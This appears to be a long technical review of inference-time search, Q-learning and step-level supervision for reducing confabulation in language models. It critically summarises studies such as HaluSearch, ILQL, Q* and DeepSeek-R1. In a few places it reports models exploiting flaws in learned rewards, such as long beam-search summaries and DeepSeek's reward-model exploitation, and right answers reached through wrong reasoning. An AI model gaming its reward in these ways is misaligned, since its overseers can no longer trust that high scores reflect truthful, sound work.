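Voting works when the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right year for an event 30% of the time and no wrong year more than 10% of the time. A vote over enough answers will almost always pick the right year. But if the right year still comes up 30% of the time and one wrong year comes up 40% of the time, the vote will almost always pick the wrong year, and accuracy will fall from 30% for a single answer to nearly zero. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, in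 general, a vote over enough samples goes to the answer the model is most likely to give.

Voting can remove arbitrary errors, which vary from one attempt to the next, but it favors misconceptions that the model repeats. If the model never learned the fact, every vote is a guess, and the program still returns one of those guesses unless it has a rule for abstaining.

On factual questions, voting has helped little. *SSRL* (2025) found that voting over more samples only marginally improved average performance across six question-answering benchmarks, although the right answer was often among the samples. Yang and colleagues also saw only marginal gains from a vote over 32 direct answers, because the right answer was often not the most common one.

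Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, measured how often voting misses a correct answer that the model gave. They tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of factual questions. On the hardest set, SimpleQA Verified, a single answer was right 6–7% of the time. On all four sets, when the models answered each question 32 times, at least one answer was right far more often than the answer chosen by vote.

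They also tried selecting answers with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations just before it answers. The probe predicted well which questions the model could answer. But between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher only about 64–65% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score therefore worked about as well as voting. A signal like this is more useful for deciding whether to abstain than for choosing an answer.

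Best-of-N replaces the vote with an evaluator. The model writes N complete answers, the evaluator scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. This can return a right answer that came up only once, provided that the evaluator scores it highest. Taking more samples raises the chance of getting a right answer, but also the chance that some wrong answer gets an undeservedly high score. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) varied N from 100 to 2,000 on problems from a mathematics competition, and best-of-N tended to get worse as N grew, while majority voting stayed about the same.

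### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Best-of-N scores only finished answers, so it uses as much computation on an answer that went wrong in its first sentence as on any other. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) also scores unfinished answers and uses more samples on the promising ones. It is best known from games such as Go and chess. The *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) recommends it for problems with too many possible sequences to try them all.

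The root of the tree is the question. Each node below it adds a piece of text, such as a sentence, so the path from the root to a node is a partial answer. For each node, the program records the number of visits, N, and the value, V, which is the average reward of the answers sampled through that node. It then repeats four steps.

The first step is selection. Starting at the root, the program moves down the tree, each time choosing the child with the highest score on

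V + w·√(ln N(parent) / N(child)).

V raises the score of children that have done well so far. The second term raises the score of children the program has rarely tried, and w sets the weight of this term. Suppose w = 0.4, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the program has visited the parent 10 times. Child A has a value of 0.7 after 6 visits, and child B has a value of 0.6 after 2. A scores 0.7 + 0.4·√(2.30/6), or about 0.95, and B scores 0.6 + 0.4·√(2.30/2), or about 1.03. The program chooses B, even though its average is lower, because two visits are too few to rule it out.

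Next, in the expansion step, the model writes several sentences that could follow the selected node. The program then runs several rollouts from each new sentence and uses their average score as the new node's value.

The last step is to back up the result to every node on the path to the root. If r is the new reward, each of these nodes gets the value

V(new) = (V(old) · N(old) + r) / (N(old) + 1).

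If the new reward under B is 0.9, B's value rises from 0.6 to (0.6 × 2 + 0.9)/3 = 0.7, and the program will choose B again in the next round. If the reward is 0, B's value falls to 0.4, its selection score drops to about 0.76, and the program returns to A.

After the last round, the program follows the best-scoring path down the tree and returns its text. The values apply only to this question, unlike those learned by Q-learning, which carry over to new questions.

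### HaluSearch

In *Think More, Hallucinate Less*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) built HaluSearch to test whether MCTS reduces false claims. Each node in the search tree was a sentence. Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2-7B wrote the text, and GPT-4 evaluated it in the main experiment. In each round, the model wrote 10 possible next sentences and completed the answer 5 times from each. The search stopped after 20 rounds, or earlier if a finished answer passed a set threshold.

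One of the test questions was whether unicorns were easily caught in medieval times. Some of the first sentences the model proposed treated unicorns as real animals, and others correctly described them as mythical. The evaluator rated the sentences describing them as mythical as safer, and the program extended those. The final answer was that unicorns don't exist.

The table shows the share of correct answers on three English question sets. HaluEval-QA and TruthfulQA both test for false claims, and TruthfulQA focuses on common misconceptions. Voting and best-of-N used 20 samples each.

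| Model and test | Direct answer | Step by step | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HaluEval-QA | 35.6% | 36.8% | 35.0% | 37.8% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 24.5% | 33.5% | 39.0% | 43.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SimpleQA | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, HaluEval-QA | 34.0% | 35.6% | 37.2% | 39.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | 26.5% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |
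| Qwen2-7B, SimpleQA | 5.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 12.5% |

Tree search also came first on three Chinese question sets, where it beat best-of-N by between 1 and 8 percentage points. The result was consistent across two models and six tests. But much of the improvement over direct answers didn't require tree search. Best-of-N alone gave Llama 19 of the 23 points it gained from tree search on TruthfulQA, but only about 2 of 10 on HaluEval-QA.

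Tree search's remaining advantage over best-of-N may come from the extra computation. With 20 rounds, 10 sentences per round and 5 completions per sentence, it could generate up to 1,000 complete answers per question, 50 times as many as best-of-N. Cheng and colleagues did not test best-of-N with a similar amount of computation, so it is unclear how much the tree itself contributes. More samples might not have made best-of-N as good, since its results can get worse as the number of samples grows.

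Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. All SimpleQA scores in the main comparison are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a sample of about 200 questions. If so, Llama answered 17 questions correctly with tree search and 11 with best-of-N. Qwen2's score of 43.69% on HaluEval-QA may be a copying error, because it is identical to its score on one of the Chinese sets and every other HaluEval-QA score is a multiple of 0.2%.

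The results are harder to interpret because GPT-4 both guided the search and graded the final answers, so any bias toward certain wrong answers could raise the measured accuracy. The graders' access to reference answers limits this problem, and best-of-N used the same evaluator. A larger concern is that GPT-4 has much more factual knowledge than the small models. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, answered 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly in tests by Wei and colleagues, compared with 3.0% for Llama here. When GPT-4 selects among a small model's many guesses, the final answer draws on the knowledge of both models, and a user with access to GPT-4 could simply ask it the question.

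Cheng and colleagues partly addressed this by training evaluators from Llama and Qwen2. One version gave only a score, and the other wrote a critique first. With the critique version, Llama reached 46.2% on HaluEval-QA and 50.0% on TruthfulQA, slightly better than with GPT-4 as the evaluator, so the search doesn't need GPT-4 while it runs. However, GPT-4 wrote the training scores and critiques after being given the correct answers, and the training questions came from the same two datasets as the test questions.

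SimpleQA contributed no training questions, so it better tests whether a small model can evaluate its own facts. On this benchmark, Qwen2's accuracy fell from 12.5% with GPT-4 as the evaluator to 6.5% with the score-only version and 8.5% with the critique version. Llama's accuracy fell less, from 8.5% to 7.5% and 7.85% respectively. Much of the gain on obscure facts seems to have depended on GPT-4's knowledge, at least for Qwen2.

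The experiment also measured only accuracy, which counts an abstention the same as a false answer, so the results don't show how many false claims the search removed. Even in the best result on SimpleQA, the model failed to answer 87.5% of the questions correctly. The search has no option to abstain when every candidate scores badly.

The evaluator rates answers from 1 to 5, where 5 means a very high risk of hallucination. Yet the selection formula favours high values, the published algorithm stops when a score reaches the threshold, and the final step follows the highest values. Taken literally, these rules would steer the search towards false claims. In the unicorn example, the program extends the sentences with low scores, so the software presumably reverses the scale somewhere, but the paper doesn't specify where, or whether the scores are also rescaled. With w = 0.4, the bonus for rarely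 tried nodes is usually smaller than a one-point difference on a five-point scale, so without rescaling the search would explore much less than in the worked example above.

The search is also slow. With the score-only evaluator, HaluSearch took 53.3 seconds per question on HaluEval-QA and reached 42.6% accuracy. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained another model to decide when to search and when to write directly. At the setting that searched least, the system took 25.4 seconds per question and reached 37.6%. Larger trees improved accuracy with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to the limits of the model's knowledge and the evaluator's accuracy.

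### Searching with a reference text

Evaluating an answer is easier when it can be compared with a document. Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, gave the model a correct reference text and used MCTS to keep its output consistent with that text. Their tree branches at every token. To avoid the computation that rollouts require, they trained a classifier to judge partial text directly. They labeled the tokens in its training examples as supported up to the first unsupported one and as unsupported from there on, so the classifier learned to detect where a reply starts to go wrong.

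They tested this with Flan-T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter model, on conversations about Wikipedia topics. The method raised an automatic score for agreement with the reference from 75.7 to 91.8 out of 100. The same classifier without a tree, adjusting only the choice of each next token, reached 87.9. Tree search with a classifier trained in an older way reached 83.9. Better training of the classifier therefore added about 8 points and the tree about 4. On news summaries, the version without a tree scored slightly higher on consistency with the article, 96.6 against 96.0.

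Human raters also found the conversations better supported, scoring them 2.37 on a three-point scale compared with 1.95 for the unaided model, although two of the three raters were among the paper's authors. ChatGPT scored 2.62 without search. The automatic score for naturalness fell from 71.7 to 62.3, so the gain in accuracy came with some loss of fluency. The method checks only for agreement with the reference, and Choi and colleagues warn that it is likely to reproduce any errors the reference contains.

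Duan and Wang (2025), in *Prompt-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Models*, offer much weaker evidence. Their version of MCTS explores less as a node collects visits and chooses between greedy and random rollouts according to the length of the problem. With GLM-4-flash, it averaged 65.6 on four parts of SciEval, a science test, compared with 62.3 for the best earlier method. But the earlier results came from a different model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Duan and Wang didn't report how GLM-4-flash does without search. Their method also scored lower than the best earlier one on two of the four parts. Despite the title, they didn't measure hallucination separately from accuracy.

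*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies MCTS to models that describe images. It scores each sentence by the model's own estimate of whether the sentence is free of false claims, then uses the better and worse continuations as training data. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026) includes document retrieval steps in the tree, which can bring in facts the model never stored.

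### How accurate the evaluator must be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested how tree search depends on its evaluator. They had CodeLlama-13B write database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and short programs to solve grade-school math problems from GSM8K. They compared tree search with best-of-N, which they call re-ranking, using five samples.

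They first simulated evaluators of different accuracy by scoring candidates against the right result and inverting the score in a chosen share of cases. Best-of-N improved steadily as the evaluator became more accurate. Tree search did worse than best-of-N when the evaluator's accuracy was 80% or lower. It improved sharply at 90%, and only then began to outperform best-of-N. With a perfect evaluator, tree search solved 76.2% of the Spider tasks and best-of-N solved 71.0%.

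Tree search needs a better evaluator than best-of-N does because it uses the scores earlier and more often. In best-of-N, a wrong score can cause the wrong candidate to be returned, but it doesn't change the other candidates. In tree search, a high score for a bad first step makes the search generate more answers that begin with that step. Chen and colleagues, using their strongest evaluators, looked at cases in which best-of-N succeeded and tree search failed. On every benchmark, the evaluator had scored a wrong candidate program above a right one in at least half of these cases.

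The real evaluators' accuracy was mostly well below 90%. Given one right and one wrong program, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored the right one higher 67.0% of the time on Spider, 64.3% on Bird and 72.1% on GSM8K. GPT-4-Turbo did so 76.5%, 76.2% and 93.8% of the time. Running the database queries and showing GPT-3.5-Turbo the results raised its accuracy to 90.0% on Spider and 89.2% on Bird. Even with these results, tree search solved 66.0% of the Spider tasks, while best-of-N solved 67.0%. On Bird, tree search with this evaluator took about 263 seconds per question, compared with 18 seconds for best-of-N.

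These models are old, and current ones are much better at judging code and mathematics. The 90% threshold also applies to these tasks and this kind of search, so it may be different for factual questions. But the evaluators improved most when they could run the programs, which isn't possible with closed-book questions.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent survey, supports the same general conclusion. It reports that search commonly brings gains of 10–40% over ordinary generation in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the results, but usually only marginal gains in open-ended writing without a way to verify correctness. With a weak evaluator, more search can lower accuracy because it finds more answers that score well for the wrong reasons. For such cases, the survey recommends best-of-N or a vote over a few samples. Its guide to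 configuring MCTS has no entry for closed-book factual questions. The nearest entry, on knowledge tasks with retrieved documents, warns that noisy scores make the search fragile.

The survey also proposes that researchers separately report the computation used for writing, scoring and outside checks, along with total time. This would make comparisons such as the one between HaluSearch and best-of-N much easier to judge.

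The reliability of a selected answer depends on the evaluator and on how often the model is right before selection. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, then out of 1,000 answers the evaluator accepts 450 right ones and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right only 5% of the time, as small models are on SimpleQA, the evaluator accepts 45 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted answers are right. To get back to 90%, the evaluator would have to accept no more than about one in every 190 wrong answers.

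Repeated attempts make this worse for a system that could otherwise abstain. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of being right on each attempt at any question, and the evaluator's mistakes are independent. If the system makes one attempt and abstains when the evaluator rejects it, it answers 4.5% of questions correctly and 9.5% wrongly. If it keeps trying until the evaluator accepts an answer, up to 20 times, it answers about 31% correctly and 65% wrongly. Both rates rise almost sevenfold. If the model has never learned the answer and can't guess it, the extra attempts only raise the chance of a false answer, from 10% to 88%.

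## Q-learning, and its combination with search

Unlike Monte Carlo tree search, Q-learning is meant to learn values that carry over to new questions, so that a program can identify a promising sentence in an answer without first completing that answer many times.

### How Q-learning works

Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward for taking action a in state s. Q-learning usually starts with all estimates at zero and corrects one of them after every step:

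Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state the step led to, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms in the brackets form the target, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward it. If the step ends the answer, the target is r.

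Suppose a model is asked for the age gap between Watts and Terry, which was 30 years. It can start by stating both birth dates, or it can say "25 years" immediately, which ends the answer. After stating the dates, it can say "30 years" or "20 years". The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The table shows the estimates after each of four episodes, where an episode is one complete answer.

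| Episode | What the model writes | Q of stating the dates | Q of "30 years" after the dates | Q of "25 years" at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dates, then "30 years" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | "25 years" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Dates, then "20 years" | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Dates, then "30 years" | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the first episode, only the last step gains value, because the program updates the opening before it has seen any reward. In the third, the value of stating the dates rises to 0.25 even though the model gets the subtraction wrong, because the target uses the value of the best next step known so far, 0.5, rather than that of the step the model took. With more episodes, the value of stating the dates approaches 1. Averaging these rollouts would give 2/3, because the model answered correctly in two of the three episodes that began with the dates. Q-learning estimates how well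 an opening can turn out if every later step is the best one, which may be much better than how the model usually does.

### Why text is harder than a game

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. With 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations, so a table of values is impractical, and a neural network has to estimate values for text it has never seen. In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual methods for estimating Q-values work poorly with so many actions. They ran into this difficulty when they tried to learn a separate Q-value for each token.

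The reward also tends to come only at the end. In the table above, the reward from the first episode reached the opening sentence on the program's second visit to it. If every token is an action and the program updates them in order, the reward moves back one token per visit, so it would take 200 visits to reach the first token of a 200-token answer. Methods that update over many steps at once are faster, but they still have only one score for all 200 tokens.

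Training can also be unstable because the network calculates its own targets, which shift as it learns. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, cite this instability as one reason why Q-learning works well in small networks but less well in large ones. They suspect that a mismatch with earlier training also contributes. Language models learn the probabilities of tokens, whereas Q-learning needs expected rewards, so researchers usually add a new, untrained output to predict those rewards, which loses some of what the model had already learned.

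### Learning values from stored text

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduces ILQL, which learns from a fixed collection of texts with rewards attached. A network based on GPT-2 small estimates Q for each possible next token and V, the value of the text so far. Ordinary Q-learning would take the maximum Q over all tokens, including those that never follow such text in the data and whose estimates are therefore guesses. ILQL instead fits V to the Q estimates of tokens that do occur, with a larger penalty when V is too low than when it is too high, so V settles near the highest of those estimates. Training also lowers the Q estimates of tokens that don't occur in the data.

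To write, the program takes the probabilities π(a | s) from a model fine-tuned on the same texts and adjusts them:

new probability ∝ π(a | s) · exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]).

The constant β sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%, and their Q-values are 0.3 and 0.7. With β = 4, the ratio of the second token's probability to the first's increases by a factor of about 5, and the probabilities become 45% and 55%. V is the same for both tokens, so it cancels out when the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

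Snell and colleagues use film reviews to illustrate the advantage of looking several steps ahead. Suppose that most positive reviews in the data begin "The movie was" and most negative ones begin "The movie wasn't", but the most positive reviews of all also begin "The movie wasn't". A method that only averages past results avoids "The movie wasn't", while Q-learning can find the highly positive reviews that begin that way.

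ILQL was tested on the word game Wordle, on asking questions to identify an image, and on writing Reddit comments. In the image task, the agent lost one point for each turn in which the right image could not yet be predicted, and two points whenever its question was answered with yes or no. ILQL averaged −5.57, compared with −10.85 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same dialogues. An ILQL agent trained without the yes-or-no penalty scored −11.12 when the penalty was applied in testing.

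Q-SFT, by Hong and colleagues, avoids the new output by storing values in the token probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to predict every token in the data. Q-SFT weights each token by its target value, which combines its reward with the best value available afterward, and spreads the remaining weight over the other tokens. If total rewards are at most 1, the learned probability lies between the token's true Q-value and that value multiplied by how often the token occurs in the data. For example, a token worth 0.8 that occurs half the time gets a learned probability between 0.4 and 0.8. To generate text, the program multiplies the token probabilities of an ordinarily fine-tuned copy by exp(β × learned probability).

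The tests covered chess, Wordle, Twenty Questions, online shopping, household tasks and robot control. In Twenty Questions, where the model loses a point for each question that isn't a correct guess, Q-SFT averaged −13.1, ILQL −14.2 and ordinary fine-tuning −17.3. ILQL did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on four of six types of household task. Both methods were built for tasks with many turns, in which an early move affects what happens later. Neither set of experiments measured whether the model's factual claims were true.

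### Steering a model without retraining it

Two methods from 2024 leave the language model unchanged and train a second network to estimate the value of partial text. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024), that value is the expected final reward if the unchanged model completes the answer. The training target averages the values of the possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, instead of taking their maximum. The network therefore learns how well the model does on average from a given point, not how well it could do.

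The program can use the values to adjust each token's probability, much as ILQL does. It can also have the model write several short blocks of text, keep the block with the highest value and continue from there. Mudgal and colleagues tested both methods on reply length and on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the block method on summary quality as well. When the reward was length, choosing among 6 blocks at a time worked about as well as choosing among 50 complete replies. For helpfulness and harmlessness, adjusting token probabilities brought little improvement. Choosing among blocks helped much more, but less than best-of-N.

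The learned values were also less accurate than the reward model that supplied the rewards. On pairs of complete replies, they matched people's preferences 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model. Unfinished replies are presumably harder to value.

Value Augmented Sampling, Han and colleagues' method, estimates values for only the most probable next tokens (20 in the summarization test) and gives all the others the average of those values. One of its tests comes close to measuring confabulation, because the reward was for attribution, meaning that the source article supports everything in the summary. For a given amount of change to the original model's behavior, the method raised this reward more than PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, did. GPT-4 chose the method's summaries over the unguided model's in 73.1% of comparisons, over PPO's in 64.8%, and over the best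 of 128 complete summaries in 49.7%. But GPT-4 appears to have judged overall quality, so these figures don't show how many unsupported claims the guidance removed.

The same method also taught GPT-3.5 to use a home-search tool, raising its success rate from 62.8% to 84.5% when the prompt included an example. In another test, more training data made the value estimates more accurate, and the guided model then earned more reward.

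A value network learns mostly from text that the unguided model tends to write. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) argues that the network therefore misjudges other kinds of text, which weakens the guidance just when it leads the model to write something different. The paper proposes collecting new answers written under guidance, retraining the network on them and repeating the process.

*Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (2025) directly tests whether learned values reduce hallucination in models that describe images. The value network predicts the long-term quality of a caption, including how well it matches the image, and a two-stage search uses these predictions to choose what to write. On 500 random photographs, the method had lower hallucination rates than all the alternatives tested, including an earlier search guided by learned values. The model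 has the evidence in its input here, as it does when summarizing an article but not when answering a closed-book question.

### Language models as Q-functions

Some language models may not need a second network. In _From r to Q*_, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) studied models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a copy of the model from before this training. It treats each answer as a whole and assigns no explicit value to individual tokens.

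Rafailov and colleagues showed that such values are nevertheless there. For the policy that earns the most reward while staying close to the earlier copy,

β log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where β now sets how strongly training holds the model to the earlier copy. V is the same for every candidate token, so the scores from which a model computes its probabilities are Q-values, up to a constant. Comparing the trained model π with the earlier copy π₀ gives each token a reward of its own, β log[π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)]. With β = 0.1, a token whose probability fell from 20% to 2% gets about −0.23, and one whose probability rose from 20% to 30% gets about +0.04.

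In one example, a Reddit user had been offered a salary of 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary to say that the offer was 250,000 for a management position. The token rewards marked both false details and changed little elsewhere, although DPO had trained the model only on judgments of whole summaries. This is a promising way to locate a false claim within a longer answer, but the evidence is a few examples, and the original post was in the prompt.

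Even without DPO, any language model's scores are the optimal Q-values for some reward, and this includes a model that constantly confabulates. Reading a model as a Q-function therefore doesn't make it more truthful. After DPO, which answers the model's values favor depends on what people preferred in the training pairs.

The result explains why a simple search can help. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step, which in a DPO model amounts to searching for high reward. GPT-4 chose the model's summaries over human-preferred ones 10–15% more often when the search used five beams. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and won less often, which Rafailov and colleagues take as a sign that the search was exploiting flaws in the learned reward.

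### The published Q* algorithm

_Q*_ (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) combines step-by-step reasoning, search and learned Q-values. The researchers, from Skywork AI and Nanyang Technological University, present their algorithm as a remedy for errors and hallucinations in multi-step reasoning. It is not the OpenAI project that the press reported on in 2023.

An action is one line of a mathematical solution or 24 tokens of a program. Each partial solution s gets a score

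f(s) = g(s) + λh(s).

The first term, g, rates the steps written so far. For grade-school problems, it is the lowest score that a separate reward model gives to any of those steps. The second term, h, estimates the reward still to come and is the highest Q-value among six possible next steps. In all the experiments, λ was 1.

The structure comes from A*, with g replacing the distance already covered and h replacing the estimated distance left. A* is guaranteed to find the shortest route if it never overestimates the remaining distance. This program looks for the highest score instead, so the same guarantee holds if h never underestimates the reward to come, but a learned Q-value may underestimate it.

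The search begins with the question alone. The program picks the partial solution with the highest f, has the model write six possible next steps, and adds the results to its list. It repeats this until the solution it picks is complete. Suppose one partial solution has g = 0.9 and h = 0.4, and another has g = 0.7 and h = 0.8. The program extends the second, because its f is 1.5 and the first's is 1.3. If all six extensions score below 1.3, it goes back to the first. In the experiments, the program collected six complete solutions this way and returned the one with the highest f.

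Wang and colleagues describe three ways to obtain the Q-values. One applies the Q-learning rule repeatedly to stored solutions, another has a stronger model such as GPT-4 finish the solution, and the third uses rollouts, which they found most effective. For the rollouts, the model writes many completions from each step in a training solution, and the step's label is the reward of the best one. A network then learns to predict these labels for new problems.

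The table gives the share of problems solved. MBPP contains short programming tasks. Best-of-N used the same Q-value network to choose among complete answers.

| Model and test | Without selection | Best-of-N | Q*, Q-values only | Q*, with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 65.2% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 80.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, MATH | 41.9% | 46.8% | 49.1% | – |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH | 50.8% | 54.3% | 55.4% | – |
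| CodeQwen1.5-7B, MBPP | 74.6% | 75.0% | – | 77.0% |

Q* beat best-of-N in every case, by 1 to 6 points. On the two mathematics tests, best-of-N achieved between half and four fifths of Q*'s improvement, so most of it came from selection alone. On MBPP, Q*'s 2-point advantage over best-of-N amounts to 10 of 500 tasks. The model writes six candidates for every step Q* extends, so Q* needs more text per finished solution than best-of-N, and the accuracy figures don't adjust for that.

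None of the three benchmarks measures factual confabulation, because every problem contains the information needed to solve it. The results show that learned values can reduce faulty reasoning on such problems, but not whether they would reduce confabulation when a model can't recall a name or date.

The labels would also be misleading on factual questions. Suppose a step leads to a right answer in 10% of completions. With 20 rollouts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so the step will probably get the label 1. In mathematics, such a step may be a sound approach that the model usually fails to carry out correctly. But a model guessing among ten equally likely names is also right 10% of the time, so its guess would be just as likely to get the label 1.

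### Why DeepSeek dropped search and step rewards

Most developers have used policy-gradient methods, which are simpler. These methods sample answers and adjust the model to make the high-scoring ones more likely, without using Q-values to choose each step. Hong and colleagues describe them as widespread for tasks with a single reply, such as question answering. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model released in January 2025, is a well-documented example. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that needs no value network.

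*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports two approaches that did not work, one of which was MCTS in the style of AlphaGo. The model tagged its reasoning steps, a value network guided the search over them, and the resulting answers were meant to train both the model and the value network for the next round. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, so the researchers limited how far each node could expand, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value network guided every step, so its errors directly lowered the quality of the output, and it was hard to train a network to judge such small steps. DeepSeek concluded that search with a trained value network can improve individual answers, but that repeatedly improving a model through its own search remains a major challenge.

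The other approach was a process reward model, which scores each intermediate step. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labeling doesn't scale. The model being trained also learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in its own training. DeepSeek cautions that these failures don't prove the approaches can't work.

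### A Q-value predicts reward, not truth

Even a perfect Q-value only predicts the reward that the designers chose, which can be far from what they want. In a Reddit experiment by Snell and colleagues, a toxicity filter gave harmless comments 0, moderately toxic ones −5 and toxic ones −10. Agents trained to avoid toxicity averaged 0 on this scale, while agents trained to win upvotes almost always won them but averaged −5.

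The same thing can happen when the reward is meant to measure quality. When Han and colleagues rewarded concise summaries, PPO earned more reward than their own method, but GPT-4 judged PPO's summaries to be worse. If raters prefer confident and detailed answers, inventing an unknown detail can have a higher Q-value than leaving it out.

Rewarding correct answers brings the value closer to the truth, but only on questions with an answer key. On a new question, the value network has to predict whether "born on 3 May" will turn out to be right, which it can do only if it encodes the birthday or detects some trace of it in the language model. It may learn more easily that the language model usually gets obscure birthdays wrong. The probe Xi and colleagues tested was similarly better at judging questions than at judging answers.

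A value of this kind can't improve the choice among dates. If all 365 birthdays have the same low value, the adjustment multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, which cancels out, so the model invents a date exactly as it would without guidance. The low value helps only if "I don't know" is among the candidates and has a higher value.

### Why the maximum overstates value

Even when the reward is good, the maximum in the Q-learning rule causes a separate problem by inflating value estimates. Suppose two possible next steps are each truly worth 0.2, and the program independently estimates each at 0 or 0.4 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.4 unless both are 0, so its expected value is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. With six possible steps, as in the Q* algorithm, it is about 0.39, nearly twice the true value. Q-learning then uses this inflated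 value as the target for the previous step, so the error spreads back toward the beginning of the answer.

ILQL counters this by making two estimates of each value and using the lower one. If the errors in the example are independent, the expected maximum falls from 0.3 to 0.175 for two steps, slightly below the true value. For six steps, it is still about 0.33. In practice, two estimates learned from the same data will often be wrong in the same direction, which weakens the correction. Controlled Decoding averages over next tokens in training instead of taking the maximum, but the program still takes a maximum when it picks the block with the highest estimate.

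This bias could make a model confabulate more, because there are many ways to invent an answer and essentially one way to abstain. Suppose the reward for abstaining is 0.3, and the program knows this exactly. Five invented answers are each right one time in five, so each is worth 0.2 and abstaining is better. But the program again estimates each answer at 0 or 0.4. It will wrongly prefer an invented answer half the time if it considers only one, and 97% of the time if it considers all five.

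## Supervising the steps or only the answer

Most of the Q-values described so far come from rewards for the final answer, so a false step can have a high value if the answer is right. Developers can instead reward each correct step. This seems better suited to preventing confabulation, because a false claim would lower the reward wherever it appeared in the reasoning.

### Two errors that cancel

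Take the question about the age gap between Watts, who was born in 1817, and Terry, who was born in 1847. Suppose a model writes:

1. Watts was born in 1820.
2. Terry was born in 1850.
3. 1850 − 1820 = 30, so the gap was 30 years.

The solution's final answer is right, but both birth years are false. Outcome supervision gives rewards or labels only for the final answer, so this solution scores as well as one with the true years. Process supervision gives rewards or labels for each intermediate step and marks step 1 as the first error. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) lists this step-level feedback as one of the advantages of process supervision, because training can then correct a model that makes a mistake midway but still reaches the right answer.

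People who label steps often stop at the first error, because it is unclear what counts as correct after that. In step 3, for example, the subtraction is correct but uses the wrong years. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows the same convention for this reason.

With either kind of supervision, developers usually train an evaluator on the labels. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model scores each step.

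### Wrong reasoning behind right answers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often a model reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss. The DeepMind team tested a 70-billion-parameter model on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. For each version of the model they rated, people read its solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly. They called the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step the trace error rate.

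One version of the model learned to imitate solutions written by people, so every step was supervised. Another wrote its own solutions and trained on those that ended in the right answer. Each version then produced 96 solutions per test problem, and a program chose the answer by majority vote or by a vote weighted by an evaluator's scores.

| Training | How the program chose | Wrong answers | Trace error rate |
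|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Outcome evaluator | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome evaluator | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process evaluator | 14.1% | 3.5% |

When answers were chosen by majority vote, the model trained only on final answers and the model trained to imitate people's step-by-step solutions got nearly the same share wrong. But about a fifth of the answer-only model's right answers came from faulty reasoning, compared with about a ninth for the imitation model. In one example, selected for its bad reasoning, the answer-only model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks.

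The trace error rates are imprecise because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% is an average, and the rate would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one were enough.

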